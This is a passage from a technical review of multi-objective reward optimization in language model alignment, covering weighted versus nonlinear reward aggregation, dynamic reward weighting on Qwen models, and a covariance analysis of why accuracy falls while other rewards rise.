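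*Projection Optimization* (2025) starts from the ESR form and combines the rewards with a weighted p-norm, which belongs to the same family as the generalized mean and has the worst reward as a limiting case. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) instead maximizes one objective while keeping the others above set minimums, and reports higher rewards than its baselines on models with 1.3 billion parameters. Such minimums normally apply to averages, as in Space Traders, which makes them a form of SER. For example, a model that is completely safe on nine prompts and completely unsafe on the tenth would satisfy a minimum average safety of 0.9.

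An objective can also represent the preferences of a group of people. MaxMin-RLHF (2024) maximized the lowest average reward among groups with different preferences, which is SER with one objective per group. This protects a minority group as a whole, although individual members may still receive bad responses.

*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) predicts separate weights for each prompt and reports better results than with fixed weights. Its objective is still linear, because it scores each response with a weighted sum. The prompt is part of the state, so prompt-dependent weights produce an ordinary scalar reward, and SER and ESR agree.

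### Weights that change during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, change the reward weights during training. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems, with rewards of 0 or 1 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Their main method gives an objective more weight when its gradient is large and points the same way as the gradients of the other objectives.

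The table compares it with fixed weights under REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, and GRPO, a variant of PPO that rates each response against others to the same prompt. The figures are averages over the undominated versions of the model saved during training.

| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Half on accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
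| GRPO | Equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| GRPO | A quarter on accuracy | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| GRPO | Changing | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Half on accuracy | 0.764 | 1,375 | 0.830 |
| REINFORCE | Equal | 0.760 | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| REINFORCE | A quarter on accuracy | 0.755 | 1,361 | 0.825 |
| REINFORCE | Changing | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |

Lu, Wang and colleagues motivate the method by noting that fixed weights miss concave parts of the front, but their results don't show that this happened. Every update still uses a weighted sum of each response's rewards. Without a nonlinear function, there is no difference between SER and ESR. A language model's policy is also stochastic, and Lu, Herman and Yu proved that the average rewards of all stochastic policies form a convex set. In the GRPO runs, raising the accuracy weight from a quarter to a half hardly changed accuracy, which suggests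 that the objectives barely conflicted.

A better explanation is that a model learns some objectives faster than others. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2 because the model had learned to be brief, and most of the weight taken from conciseness went to accuracy. With GRPO, training with changing weights took an average of 62.6 steps to reach its Pareto front, compared with 71.5 for fixed weights. Lu, Wang and colleagues found that their methods helped little on two other models, from Mistral and Meta, for which shortening responses did reduce accuracy.

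Other training settings had even larger effects. In a separate experiment with a constant learning rate and normal clipping, REINFORCE with half the weight on accuracy reached an accuracy of 0.789, a length of 837 tokens and a clarity of 0.977. With a falling learning rate and clipping effectively switched off, the same weights gave the results in the table: an accuracy of 0.764, a length of 1,375 tokens and a clarity of 0.830. The changing weights closed only part of the gap in length and clarity.

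That separate experiment tested a simpler method, which multiplies all rewards by a common factor whenever the model extends the front. Standard GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so a common factor should cancel out. Accuracy under GRPO nevertheless rose by 0.018 with one set of weights and fell by 0.007 with another. These differences are probably noise, unless the code departs from standard GRPO.

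### Why accuracy falls while other rewards rise

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compare nine methods, including fixed weights, the changing weights just described and a smoothed Chebyshev function. Their formulation applies the function to each response before averaging, which is ESR. They define interference as one objective falling well below its peak while another improves. On the same three objectives, this happened in 19 of 30 runs, including those of a tenth method of their own, and accuracy was always the objective that fell.

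To explain this, they consider a small idealized update that multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηs), where s is its score and η the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The average of reward rₘ then changes by approximately:

η Cov(rₘ, s)

An objective therefore improves if responses that do well on it also tend to have high scores. Suppose a model produces two kinds of response equally often, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). With equal weights, they score 1/3 and 2/3. The covariance of accuracy with the score is −1/12, so training makes the inaccurate responses more common.

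A response worth (1, 1, 1) would have the highest weighted sum. If the model can produce one but training fails to reach it, the optimizer is at fault. If the model can't, the short wrong answer scores highest under equal weights, and the designer has chosen the wrong objective. The minimum or the product would no longer reward that answer, but both would score the two common responses at 0, so the model would learn nothing until it sampled a response with all three qualities. If one in 100 responses has all three and the model samples eight per prompt, only about 8% of prompts provide any signal.

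Both kinds of failure occurred in the experiments. With equal weights, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell by 0.141 from its peak, to 0.359. When Lu and Jiang trained the same model on accuracy alone, its accuracy still fell by 0.059, to 0.535. So about two fifths of the decline occurs even without a competing objective.

The rest is harder to explain. Accuracy had a negative covariance with the score on fewer than 1% of the training prompts, so the idealized updates should have raised it, but it fell. Lu and Jiang reply that their law covers only a single step. But a series of steps that each raise accuracy cannot lower it, so either the real updates differed from the idealized ones or the gains on the training prompts didn't carry over to the test. The law's predictions fit better on an instruction-following test, where helpfulness had a negative covariance with the score on 42% of prompts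 and fell by 0.04, while compliance with the instructions rose by 0.19.

COVER raises an objective's weight whenever that objective's covariance falls below a target. With the highest target, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. If clarity stayed near its ceiling, the overall score fell slightly under the original equal weights. By then COVER had moved 74% of the weight to accuracy, having raised accuracy's weight at every step. Much of the accuracy gain may therefore come from giving accuracy more weight, which a simple schedule of rising weights could also do.

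The Chebyshev function also kept accuracy higher than equal weights did, ending at 0.44 in a single run, but its responses were three to four times as long as COVER's. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of method. On Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model of similar size, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives under the same training procedure. Of the other two, one failed to learn and the other, fixed equal weights, was the only method to cause interference, with accuracy falling 0.20 from its peak.

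The objective's clearest fault appeared when Lu and Jiang trained a model to summarize news articles. With a weighted sum, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Faithfulness rose because such short summaries have little room for errors, but coverage of the article fell from 0.241 to 0.054. COVER did not prevent this. Scoring each summary by the smaller of its coverage and faithfulness would keep the model from making up for lost coverage by being more faithful.
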